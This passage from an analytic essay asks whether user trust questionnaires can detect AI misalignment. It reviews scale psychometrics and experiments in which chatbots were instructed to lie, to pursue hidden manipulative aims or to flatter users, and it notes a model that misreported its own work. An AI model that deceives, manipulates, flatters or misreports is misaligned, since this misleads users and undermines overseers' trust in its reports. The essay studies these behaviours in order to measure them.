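In the same study, alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items, which indicates good to excellent internal consistency. These two figures and the correlation of −0.70 imply an alpha of about 0.94 for all twelve items together, and McGrath and colleagues report 0.94 for the twelve-item score in one of their own samples. The single score that Scharowski and colleagues advise against therefore has an alpha as high as that of the trust score they recommend. A high alpha doesn't show that a score measures only one thing, let alone that it measures the right thing.

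Part of the reason is that near-synonyms raise alpha. Among the Army participants, answers to "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable" correlated at 0.90. The researchers learned almost nothing new from the second item, but it helped make the scale look consistent.

In Scharowski and colleagues' two-factor model, the items on confidence, dependability, reliability and general trust have the highest loadings, all about 0.95, while integrity has 0.75. The S-TIAS, a short scale, uses three of those four items. There are good statistical grounds for dropping integrity to keep a short scale consistent, because people's answers about integrity vary somewhat independently of their other answers. For research on alignment, that independence is a reason to keep the item.

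### Two factors, but not competence and intent

The two factors may come from how the items are worded. All the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively, and a second factor can appear simply because some people misread negative statements or answer them carelessly. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention that it has misled researchers studying software usability and the look of websites. They defend the distinction by arguing that theories of trust had predicted it. Sociologists and psychologists have long argued that distrust is more than a lack of trust and comes with stronger emotions, such as fear.

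Limited data support scoring trust and distrust separately. Trust correlated at 0.41 with pleasant feelings and −0.32 with unpleasant ones, while distrust correlated at −0.17 and 0.46, so distrust scores are not simply the reverse of trust scores. However, the mood questionnaire also lists pleasant and unpleasant words separately, and a habit of rejecting negative words would produce much the same pattern. Wright and colleagues found that trust scores correlated with people's estimates of the agent's error rate in all four conditions of an experiment, whereas distrust scores did so reliably in only one. The experiment had only 20 participants, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

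The same small experiment shows that the scoring method can change a conclusion. Participants worked with a target-recognition agent that learned from them in different ways. On the single score, they trusted it significantly less when they had to direct its learning than when it showed them what it had inferred. When the researchers scored trust and distrust separately, trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50, which narrowly missed significance, and distrust did not change reliably. A company that chooses between one score and two after seeing its results gives itself an extra chance of finding a rise in trust.

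Whichever explanation is right, it seems sensible to report both scores, because anyone can combine them later. But the split between trust and distrust does not separate competence from intent. The trust factor includes integrity as well as reliability, and the distrust factor includes deception, wariness and harm. Wright and colleagues' exploratory analysis could have grouped the intent items together, but it didn't. In their data, "The system has integrity" correlated at 0.81 with "The system is dependable" but at only 0.37 with the reversed answers to "The system is deceptive". With one questionnaire per person, the second figure rose to 0.57, still much lower than 0.81. The participants evidently took integrity in a machine to mean something like soundness.

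The chatbot videos suggest that ratings of deception have a similar weakness. The faulty chatbot made elementary mistakes, but the description of the video doesn't suggest that it intended to mislead. Trust fell from 4.57 for the good chatbot to 2.00 for the bad one, a very large effect and the best evidence in the study that TIAS scores respond to a known difference between systems. Distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81. If the items on suspicion, wariness and harm had accounted for the whole increase, they would have had to rise by an average of more than four points on a 7-point scale. It is much more likely that people also rated the chatbot as more deceptive or underhanded because it made mistakes.

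Questionnaire items about an assistant's intent, such as whether it is deceptive, are hard to use as a separate measure of alignment because users' answers may also reflect its competence. If a company fixes its assistant's arithmetic, users may start to rate it as less deceptive, even if it misreports its own work as often as before. Breaking the score down by item would then seem to show an improvement in honesty that had not happened.

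### Influences from outside the system

Some of the variation in trust scores has nothing to do with the system. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, trust correlated at 0.41 with pleasant feelings, such as being enthusiastic, active and alert, while watching the video. Very little of this correlation arises because the good videos increased both the feelings and the trust. The same rough correction as before leaves the correlation among ratings of a single video at about 0.4. People who had watched the same video of a chatbot trusted it more if they felt more enthusiastic, and such feelings account for about 17% of the variation in their trust scores.

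It isn't clear whether enjoyment raises trust, or whether people who trust AI readily may enjoy watching it work more. In either case, these differences between viewers are not evidence about the chatbot. They would not bias a comparison of two versions if the users of both were equally cheerful, but they would if an update made the assistant more fun to use and that enjoyment raised users' ratings.

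The questionnaire itself may also influence the answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, tested whether the TIAS could bias responses and found that it skewed them toward positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, so the bias may have affected many studies.

If the bias adds the same amount to every score, it cancels out when a company compares two versions and does not affect the rise from 4.8 to 5.2. But the company could not conclude that users trust the assistant on balance just from 5.2 being above the middle of the scale. A positive skew can also hide increases in trust, because users who already answer 6 or 7 have little room to go higher.

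Other evidence also suggests that the level of a trust score means little by itself. After the video of the faultless chatbot, the same people gave average trust scores of 4.57 on the TIAS and 5.49 on the Situational Trust Scale, an eight-item questionnaire about trust in a particular situation that also runs from 1 to 7. A company could therefore raise its average score by nearly a point by switching questionnaires. The scales are much more consistent in showing which systems people trust more. Across all the videos, TIAS trust scores correlated at 0.85 with scores on the Situational Trust Scale and its version for self-driving cars.

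Changes in wording are harder to track. According to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, researchers alter questionnaire items in more than half of publications, usually by replacing "the system" with a name for the technology being studied. Few then check whether the altered scale still works. Other research has found that people judge the same technology differently when it has a different name. In a company's survey, "the assistant has integrity" might become a statement with the product's brand name in it, and users could then be rating the company. If the wording changed between the surveys for the old and new versions, the company could not attribute a rise in scores to the update.

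### Other questionnaires

The TIAS is one of many trust scales. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 narrative review by Kohn and colleagues that identified 30 separate scales for aspects of trust in technology, and many single questions. With so many available, it matters whether they measure the same thing.

Two scales that are both labelled measures of "trust in automation" apparently measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the TIAS with a scale that Chancey and colleagues had adapted to fit Lee and See's theory, with separate factors for performance, process and purpose. They reanalysed data from earlier experiments and found the two scales only weakly related. Under Cronbach and Meehl's approach to validation, this would count against at least one of the scales,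 because measures of the same attribute should agree. Yamani and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that the scales capture different characteristics of trust and that researchers may want both. A company that uses one of them should not expect its result to hold on the other.

Several alternatives have subscales that are more informative than a single trust score. In 2000, Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published a general questionnaire about trust in computers. *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) describes it as having poor criterion validity despite high internal consistency (alpha above 0.94). Moritz Körber's questionnaire for automation includes questions about the developers. Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, written for robots, has subscales for moral qualities. Robert Hoffman and colleagues recommended a short scale for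 explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs.

The newest scale in the table comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. They began with 72 items from existing questionnaires and interviews, and surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States to find which items belonged together. They then confirmed the result with another 1,426 people. The final scale has 22 items, and its four-factor model met the usual standards of fit (RMSEA = 0.055, CFI = 0.956).

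| Scale | Items | Subscales | Does any subscale concern intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | reliability, technical competence, understandability, confidence (or faith), personal attachment | No |
| Körber | 19 | reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, familiarity, intention of developers, propensity to trust, trust in automation | Only the developers' intent |
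| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (first version) | 16 | reliable, capable, ethical, sincere | Yes, "ethical" and "sincere" |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | none | No |
| Sun and colleagues | 22 | affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, perceived risk | Partly |

For a company interested in alignment, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust looks like the best choice of these, because it at least lets users describe a system as capable but insincere. Körber's scale measures familiarity separately from trust, which avoids the problem with the TIAS's twelfth item. But its questions about intent have the same weakness as Lee and See's "purpose", because they are about the makers rather than the model.

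The "benevolence and integrity" subscale in Sun and colleagues' questionnaire is less relevant to alignment than its name suggests. Most of its five items come from research on interpersonal trust and are about confiding in the AI, such as whether it would think the user's worries are silly. Only one item, "AI would not knowingly do anything to hurt the organization I am part of", comes close to alignment. The questionnaire also includes the TIAS items on deception, underhandedness, suspicion and harm, but under "perceived risk". That factor was more closely related to competence trust (0.60) than to benevolence and integrity (0.46). This fits the chatbot video results, where people seemed to judge deceptiveness partly by how often a system was wrong.

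Sun and colleagues tested the scale's criterion validity mainly against facts about the respondents. Trust correlated at 0.59 with how important generative AI was in their daily lives, at 0.44 with how often they used it, and at 0.38 with how addicted to it they felt. These findings are reasonable for a study of who adopts the technology, but they can't show that people trust generative AI because it serves them well. A model that encouraged dependence would presumably produce the same correlations.

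Other recent scales address intent more directly. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* includes a statement that AI technology is honest and doesn't exploit what it knows about its users or its power over them. This is close to what a company would want to know about alignment, but hardly any user can check it, so people have to answer from their general impression of AI or of the firms that make it.

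## Experiments that vary how trustworthy the system is

If people rated honest and dishonest assistants the same on a trust scale, a rise in the score would not be evidence that an assistant had become more honest. The chatbot videos described earlier showed only that trust falls steeply when a system makes basic mistakes. Other experiments vary honesty as well as competence, and a few hide the fault from the raters.

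### Written scenarios

The strongest results in favour of the scales come from McGrath and colleagues, who ran two studies of 270 Americans each. Every participant read a short story about using one AI system and then filled in the TIAS. The system in the story performed either well or badly in the first study, and had either high or low integrity in the second.

One story is about Cell Select, a website whose AI assistant helps people choose a phone plan. In the low-performance version, the customer took the assistant's top suggestion and later found that the plan had poor reception and too little data. In the low-integrity version, the assistant put companies that had paid for a better position at the top of the list without telling the customer, who ended up with a needlessly expensive plan. In the good versions, the best plan was at the top.

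| What varied | System | Mean trust, worse version | Mean trust, better version | d | Chance that the better version gets the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Self-driving car | 2.95 | 4.55 | 1.6 | 87% |
| Performance | Phone-plan assistant | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 | 91% |
| Performance | Medical diagnosis app | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 | 91% |
| Integrity | Self-driving car | 3.03 | 4.78 | 1.61 | 87% |
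| Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.48 | 96% |
| Integrity | Airline booking app | 3.18 | 4.83 | 1.5 | 86% |

The effect size d is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings within a group. It is easier to interpret as a probability. Pick one person at random who read about the better version and one who read about the worse version. If the ratings in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the chance that the first person gave the higher score is

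$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 is there because the difference between two random ratings varies more than a single rating does. When d is 0 the chance is 50%, and when d is 1.5 it is 86%.

These effects are much larger than the one in the company's survey. With the standard deviation of 1.2 assumed earlier, the rise from 4.8 to 5.2 is a d of 0.33, so a random user of the new version would give a higher score than a random user of the old one only 59% of the time. The stories show that the TIAS responds to gross faults, but an update to a commercial assistant usually changes the assistant by less than such faults would.

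Each d in the table comes from only about 90 people. The largest, for integrity on the TIAS, fell to 1.8 when McGrath and colleagues gave the phone-plan stories to 362 new participants in October 2023. A d of 1.8 still means a 90% chance that a random reader of the high-integrity story scores the system higher than a random reader of the low-integrity story.

About half of these participants filled in the S-TIAS, the three-item short form, instead. Its scores rose from 2.66 for the incompetent assistant to 5.22 for the competent one (d = 2.1), and from 2.92 for the dishonest assistant to 5.30 for the honest one (d = 1.9). The second result is a little surprising, since none of the three items mentions integrity. People who learn that an assistant hid its sponsors apparently lose confidence in it generally. The incompetent and dishonest assistants got nearly the same score, so a low score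 doesn't show which fault an assistant has. A single score from the full TIAS has the same weakness. In these two studies, incompetence and dishonesty each lowered it by 1.60 points.

Trust scores also predicted what people said they would do. After the TIAS, participants rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation." For the phone-plan assistant in the first study, participants' age, gender, education, general tendency to trust and version of the story together explained 42% of the variation in these intentions. Adding the trust score raised this to 73%, and the total ranged from 70% to 88% across the six rows of the table. That is good criterion validity for a measure of trust. But McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions. Someone who has just agreed that they can trust a system will also probably want to sound consistent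 a few questions later.

McGrath and colleagues also asked people how readily they trust machines in general. In every comparison, this tendency correlated more strongly with trust in the better version of a system than with trust in the worse one, though sometimes only slightly. In the first study, the correlation was 0.67 for the self-driving car that performed well and 0.15 for the one that performed badly. A clear fault seems to outweigh people's general attitude to machines. When people see no fault, that attitude can account for much of the variation in trust scores, as it did for the better car (0.67², or 45%). Most users of a commercial assistant probably see no fault most of the time.

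### Disclosed and concealed faults

The low-integrity story about Cell Select includes the sentence "You were not told that the first results were sponsored." A real customer would see only a list with a plan at the top, much as they would with the honest assistant, and might never find out that they had paid too much. The experiment therefore measures how much people trust an assistant they know to be dishonest.

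A fault is disclosed if the rater knows about it from a story, a warning or a mistake they can recognise. It is concealed if the system has it but the rater has no good way to find out. The company's trust score is useful as evidence of alignment only if it also drops when the system has concealed faults, because the company can find disclosed ones by reading its complaints.

A second limitation of the integrity stories is that the dishonest phone-plan assistant also gave worse results than the honest one, so some readers may have trusted it less because they resented the higher bill. To isolate the effect of honesty, the dishonest assistant would have to take the sponsors' money and still recommend an equally good plan. Any fall in trust would then have to come from the assistant's conduct.

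### Advisors that argue for wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what happens when people have to discover an advisor's faults for themselves. The researchers controlled how accurate the advisors were. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

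The advisor was usually a chatbot, running on GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it to argue for a given answer and to lie if that helped. Depending on the condition, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Participants with feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the others never learned whether the advisor had been right.

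The table gives the share of participants who switched in the fifth conversation, grouped by how accurate the advisor was in the first four.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot conversations | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, chatbot conversations | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
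| 4, chatbot advisor | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Of the 420 participants in the third experiment, the 217 who are not in the table saw a one-line hint with the AI's answer instead of having a conversation. Hints were less persuasive than conversations, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% of participants followed a hint from a source that had been right and 6% followed one from a source that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. In the fourth experiment, other participants played the human advisors, which brought the total to 386.

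People learned to rely more on the better chatbot only when they received feedback. In the second experiment, an advisor that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The third experiment randomly assigned people to feedback and confirmed this, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

Even with feedback, 61% of people in the first experiment followed an advisor on the fifth question after it had just misled them four times. But they had felt very unsure about that question, so about 40% would have switched by chance, and the advisor's final answer was correct for about half of them. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one people had been most confident about and had answered correctly, and only 21% switched to the answer of an advisor with a bad record.

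The 67% in the same row is more worrying for anyone who wants to use trust as evidence of alignment. These people had seen proof that the advisor was right in four conversations. It then argued for a falsehood, and two-thirds of them abandoned a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Their trust was reasonable given the advisor's record, but the record did not show what the advisor would do next. A model that behaves well whenever users can check its work would earn the same kind of trust.

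### Ratings with and without feedback

After the conversations, participants rated the advisor from 1 to 7 on six questions. The question closest to measuring trust was how likely they would be to follow the advisor's recommendations in a real situation. The table gives the mean ratings on four of the questions in the first experiment, in which everyone received feedback.

| Question | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
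|---|---|---|---|
| How likely would you be to follow its advice? | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| How often did it say things that were wrong? | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How likely is it that it made errors or had incorrect information? | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| How likely is it that someone instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer? | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

People trusted the worst advisor least, as expected if the scales track trustworthiness. But they gave nearly the same trust rating to the advisor that was always right and the one that was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on two-choice questions, even though they knew the second had been wrong more often. The fourth experiment compared the same two levels of accuracy and found better support for the scales. The accurate chatbot received a trust rating of 5.4, and the mixed one received 4.0. For human advisors, the difference between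 4.3 and 3.8 was not significant.

Without feedback, the ratings only partly reflected the advisor's accuracy. In the second experiment, participants correctly estimated that the accurate advisor had been wrong less often (3.0) than the other two (4.0 each), but they could not distinguish the advisor that was wrong half the time from the one that was always wrong. The trust rating was 4.5 for the accurate advisor and 3.9 for each of the others. That difference was not significant, but with only 35 to 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real one. Participants also thought the always-wrong advisor was less likely to have made errors than the half-wrong one (4.1 against 4.9), although it had made more.

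In the third experiment, the advisor's accuracy affected a different set of ratings. Without feedback, participants who talked with the always-wrong advisor rated it less persuasive than the accurate one and thought it more likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Their trust ratings and their estimates of how often it was wrong did not differ reliably. Among participants who saw only hints, ratings did not differ on any question.

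No single rating distinguished good advisors from bad ones in both experiments without feedback. But Jones and colleagues observe that where ratings and behaviour disagreed, the ratings were usually more sensitive to the advisor's quality. This supports asking people, since a company that looked only at how often users followed its assistant's advice would have learned nothing in these conditions. It would have learned more from asking users directly about errors or deception than from asking them about trust.

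People's own knowledge probably explains what they did notice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which were mostly about questions people felt sure of, the chatbot without feedback persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. They resisted particular claims but did not become more wary of the chatbot in the fifth conversation. People often ask an assistant about things they don't know, so they will usually be less able to notice errors than these participants were. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) describes a similar problem with health questions. Participants who did not know where the answers came from rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

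### Telling error from deception

The last two rows of the table of ratings are the most relevant to alignment. A mistaken assistant lacks competence, while one that misleads users on purpose is pursuing something other than what they want. In the first experiment, people who had dealt with the always-wrong advisor rated the explanation that it had made errors at 5.7 and the true explanation, that someone had told it to mislead them, at 5.9. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice, and warn that users might mistake signs of misalignment for innocent errors.

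That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because participants may have thought both that the advisor had bad instructions and that it got its facts wrong. They were right to rate deliberate deception highly, at 5.9 out of 7, but they did not prefer that explanation to the innocent one. They may also have been more likely than ordinary users to suspect deception, because the consent form disclosed that the study involved it.

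The experiments also lack an advisor that is honestly mistaken. The evidence that a high deception rating provides depends on the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{high deception rating} \mid \text{deceptive advisor})}{P(\text{high deception rating} \mid \text{honestly mistaken advisor})}$$

and these experiments give information only about the top of the fraction. If an honest advisor with the same number of errors also averaged 5.9, the rating would be no evidence of deception at all. The chatbot videos suggest that the bottom of the fraction may be high too, since mistakes alone probably raised ratings of deceptiveness there.

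The third experiment contains the best evidence that people can tell deception from honest error. Without feedback, the deception rating was higher for the always-wrong chatbot than for the accurate one, while the rating for honest error did not differ reliably. This is what one would expect if people had sensed that the chatbot was arguing in bad faith. However, finding a significant difference on only one rating does not show that the effects on the two ratings differ significantly from each other, and the second experiment found no such effect on the deception rating. In the fourth experiment, where everyone had feedback, both ratings were higher for the half-wrong chatbot than for the accurate one (4.8 vs. 3.5 for deception and 4.3 vs. 3.2 for error).

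Interviews and comments show how people explain away odd behaviour by a chatbot. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied reactions to manipulative design in chatbots, such as excessive flattery. Some participants hesitated to object because they were unsure whether the behaviour was intentional, or assumed "that's probably just how the LLM works". One participant, who knew little about AI, took a potentially biased suggestion as objective fact with "no room for deception or manipulation". Users who think this way would not lower their rating of an assistant's honesty even after noticing something strange, because they don't think a chatbot can be dishonest.

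Several features of Jones and colleagues' experiments limit how far the results apply to a company's survey. Participants answered single questions rather than a validated scale such as the TIAS, which might have been more sensitive. In the first three experiments, they were students at one American university, averaging about 21 years old, and they earned nothing extra for correct answers. The fourth experiment used a broader group of adults but gave all of them feedback, so the results without feedback come only from students.

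The advisors also misled people on the researchers' instructions, and a model that learned to mislead through training may behave differently. A chatbot told to defend a false answer has to do so in every conversation, however implausible the answer, and that can reveal the deception. On the questions that the researchers kept for the fourth experiment, GPT-4.5 conceded that the participant was right in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. A model that misreports its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, can choose when to do so and usually knows more about the work than the user does. Trust ratings would probably be less sensitive to that kind of deception than to the kind in these experiments.

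### Assistants with a hidden aim

A few recent experiments have simulated misalignment more closely by giving a chatbot an aim that conflicts with the user's interests and telling it to keep the aim secret. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask such a chatbot for advice on everyday topics. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing their money towards high-risk decisions. For about half of the participants, the interface displayed a warning after the third reply, labelled the manipulative passages and explained what the chatbot was trying to achieve. The other half used the same chatbot without the warning, labels or explanation.

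Without the warnings, people rated the statement "I trust this conversational partner had good intentions" an average of 5.02 out of 7. With them, the average was 3.51 (d = 0.84). By the same conversion as before, a random person without the warnings would give a higher rating than a random person with them 72% of the time. Both groups had a chatbot with the same secret instructions, so the 1.5-point difference came from what people knew about it. That difference is nearly four times the rise that the company took as a sign of better alignment.

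The other ratings show that people who know about a bad aim can partly separate it from competence. The warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot as "ethical" (d = 0.85) more than ratings of it as "capable" (d = 0.52). Both words are single items from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, the questionnaire with separate subscales for moral qualities. Since the warnings gave no reason to think the chatbot less capable, a bad opinion of one quality seems to lower ratings of the others.

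A notice about manipulation might lower the ratings of any chatbot, including an honest one. Smith and colleagues did not test an honest chatbot, with or without warnings, so their experiment can't rule this out. There is also no baseline for the 5.02. Perhaps an honest chatbot would have scored 6, which would mean that users sensed part of the problem without a warning.

Participants might not have sensed much of the manipulation. Smith and colleagues had based their labels on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, and they tried to replace these with judgements based on the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately (κ between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Ordinary users are unlikely to be much better at identifying manipulative replies than the people who designed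 the study. On the other hand, an early version of the chatbot was so pushy that participants in the pilot interviews often recognised its intent by themselves, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. Manipulation that crude would presumably affect scores on a trust scale.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) includes a neutral assistant for comparison, but it reports how many people found each assistant helpful, not how much they trusted it. In conversations about financial decisions, 97.5% found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 86.8% for one with a hidden manipulative aim. In conversations about emotional problems, the figures were nearly the same, at 87.1% and 86.4%.

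In the financial conversations, not finding the assistant helpful was about five times as common among users of the manipulative one (13.2% against 2.5%). This likelihood ratio is imprecise because so few people were dissatisfied, but it fits the earlier argument that low ratings are more informative than high ones. Finding the assistant helpful was almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio of 0.89. In the emotional conversations, neither answer was informative, perhaps because bad advice about a friendship is harder to notice than a bad financial option.

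Trust can rise even after a conversation with a chatbot that is trying to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. In the first study, with 1,092 participants, 26.5% of the claims made by the chatbot arguing for the theory were false, compared with 11.8% for the chatbot arguing against it. Trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale after conversations with the chatbot arguing for the theory and by 0.37 points after conversations with the one arguing against it.

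The difference between the two groups was small (a standardised effect of 0.09), and the researchers had not planned to test it. A second study, with 814 people, found an effect of the same size that narrowly missed significance, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect across all four of its studies combined. It is therefore uncertain whether the misleading chatbot gained more trust, but it is clearer that it did not lose any and that people rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that one reason the promoter seemed more collaborative is that it was taking the participants' side, since they had chosen theories that they found partly credible. This makes the result partly a case of sycophancy.

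A smaller study found a similar result over a longer conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages for seven days with a human and with a language model posing as a human, both following the same romance scam script. The model got higher trust scores. This is weak evidence about trust in AI because the participants did not know they were rating an AI system, but it shows that a system following a fraud script can score high on a trust questionnaire.

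To test a trust scale directly against alignment, researchers would need assistants that are equally competent and differ only in a concealed aim. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) built suitable pairs for *The Hidden Puppet Master*. For example, when a user says they feel lonely, one version tries to make them dependent on the chatbot, while the other gives support that preserves their independence. They used these pairs to study how the conversations changed the beliefs of 1,035 people. A test of the TIAS could use the same pairs and add a third version that is well-meaning but makes honest mistakes. If users who had not been warned gave the manipulative version lower scores than the supportive one, the scale would be detecting something about alignment. If their answers to the items on deception and integrity also differed between the manipulative and mistaken versions, those items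 would be measuring more than competence.

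## Experiments that raise trust without improving the system

A trust score would be strong evidence of alignment if it rose mainly when a system became more trustworthy. Researchers can test this by changing something else, such as how readily a chatbot agrees with people, and seeing whether the score still rises. If it does, the same factor could explain results like the company's rise from 4.8 to 5.2. Much of this research is about sycophancy, and its results are mixed.

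### Approval in personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports the largest experiments, three studies with 2,405 Americans in total and analysis plans registered in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being the narrator of a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the narrator. Participants read a reply that either approved of the narrator's actions or agreed with the forum.

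In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat each participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

Afterwards, participants filled in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues lists the items. Moral trust is the average of six ratings, including whether the AI is truthful, is genuine and has integrity. Performance trust is the average of four, including whether the AI is capable and dependable. Both scores run from 0 to 7. The table shows the effect of the approving replies compared with the disapproving ones.

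| Experiment | Participants | Performance trust | Moral trust | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written disputes, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Written disputes, with a human or AI label | 801 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live conversation | 800 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The live-conversation effects on trust are almost as large as the company's rise. Converted to a 1-to-7 scale, they would be 0.37 and 0.39 points. The published confidence intervals imply a d of about 0.3, compared with 0.33 for the company.

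Moral trust, the subscale closest to alignment, rose about as much as performance trust, so a company that looked at the two subscales separately would have seen no sign of a problem. Participants also called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the preprint reports that they mentioned objectivity about equally often for both chatbots.

The evidence that the approving replies were worse is fairly good for the written disputes, where they contradicted the forum's consensus. Cheng and colleagues also had participants write to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The evidence is weaker for the live conversations, because nobody established who had been right and the second chatbot disapproved of whatever the participant had done. That experiment shows that people trust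 a chatbot more when it approves of them, but not that they prefer a flatterer to an honest advisor.

None of the three experiments had a neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show whether approval raised trust or disapproval lowered it. The difference matters to the company because its old version presumably didn't condemn users.

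### Whether agreement adds trust or disagreement costs it

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the missing comparison. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The default persona had no special instructions. They instructed the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider. They instructed the third persona to be mildly sycophantic and the fourth to be strongly sycophantic. They first tested the personas without human participants.

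| Persona | Replies that validated the user | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | Accuracy after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Default | 78% | 54% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 54% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 54% | 9% |

The personas had about the same knowledge but differed greatly in whether they stuck to a correct answer when a user kept arguing for a wrong one. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the personas. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.73 for the objective persona and 4.26 for the default. The adjusted difference was 0.52, equivalent to about 0.8 on a 7-point scale, or twice the company's rise. Neither sycophantic persona was trusted significantly more than the default, although with about 50 people per persona,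 the study could have missed a small gain.

Sycophancy is a good explanation for a rise in trust if the old version of the system was fairly blunt, but if it already agreed with most of what users said, more sycophancy may not have raised the trust score. A company could find out which case applies by running both versions through a sycophancy test.

The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants could not see the objective persona's main advantage. They may also have disliked its tone more than its independence. They rated it 0.78 points less respectful than the default, and Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone and agreement together. The effect on the company's score would be the same, though, whether tone or agreement caused it.

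The earlier illustrative calculation used a probability of 0.7 that ratings would rise if alignment improved and 0.8 if the assistant only became more agreeable. These results suggest that both figures are too high for an assistant that is already agreeable and improves by standing firm on correct answers. If they were 0.3 and 0.5, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6, and a rise in trust would lower the probability that alignment had improved from 50% to about 38%. Other improvements, such as asking permission before acting, might affect trust differently.

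### When flattery lowers trust

Some experiments find that sycophancy reduces trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half of them used the standard version of ChatGPT, and half used a custom version told to agree with whatever they believed. Half of each group learned the correct answer after every question. All participants filled in Hoffman and colleagues' eight-item trust scale before and after the experiment.

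Trust in the sycophantic version fell significantly among users who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but did not change significantly among those who didn't (p = 0.26). Trust in the standard version rose whether or not users saw the answers. The obvious interpretation is that people lose trust in a sycophantic system once they see that it is wrong, much as feedback taught people to avoid bad advisors in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

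Carro nevertheless concludes that sycophancy lowered trust whether or not people could check the answers. The questionnaire gives little support for this, although with only about 25 people in each subgroup, a real fall in trust scores could easily have gone undetected. The comments give some support. Of the 16 people who never saw the correct answers and kept following the sycophantic version throughout, 15 said its answers were unreliable or inaccurate.

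The flattery was also unusually crude, as Carro acknowledges. The study excluded 70 people, some of them because the custom version had given them accurate answers. An assistant that flatters only some of the time would be harder to detect.

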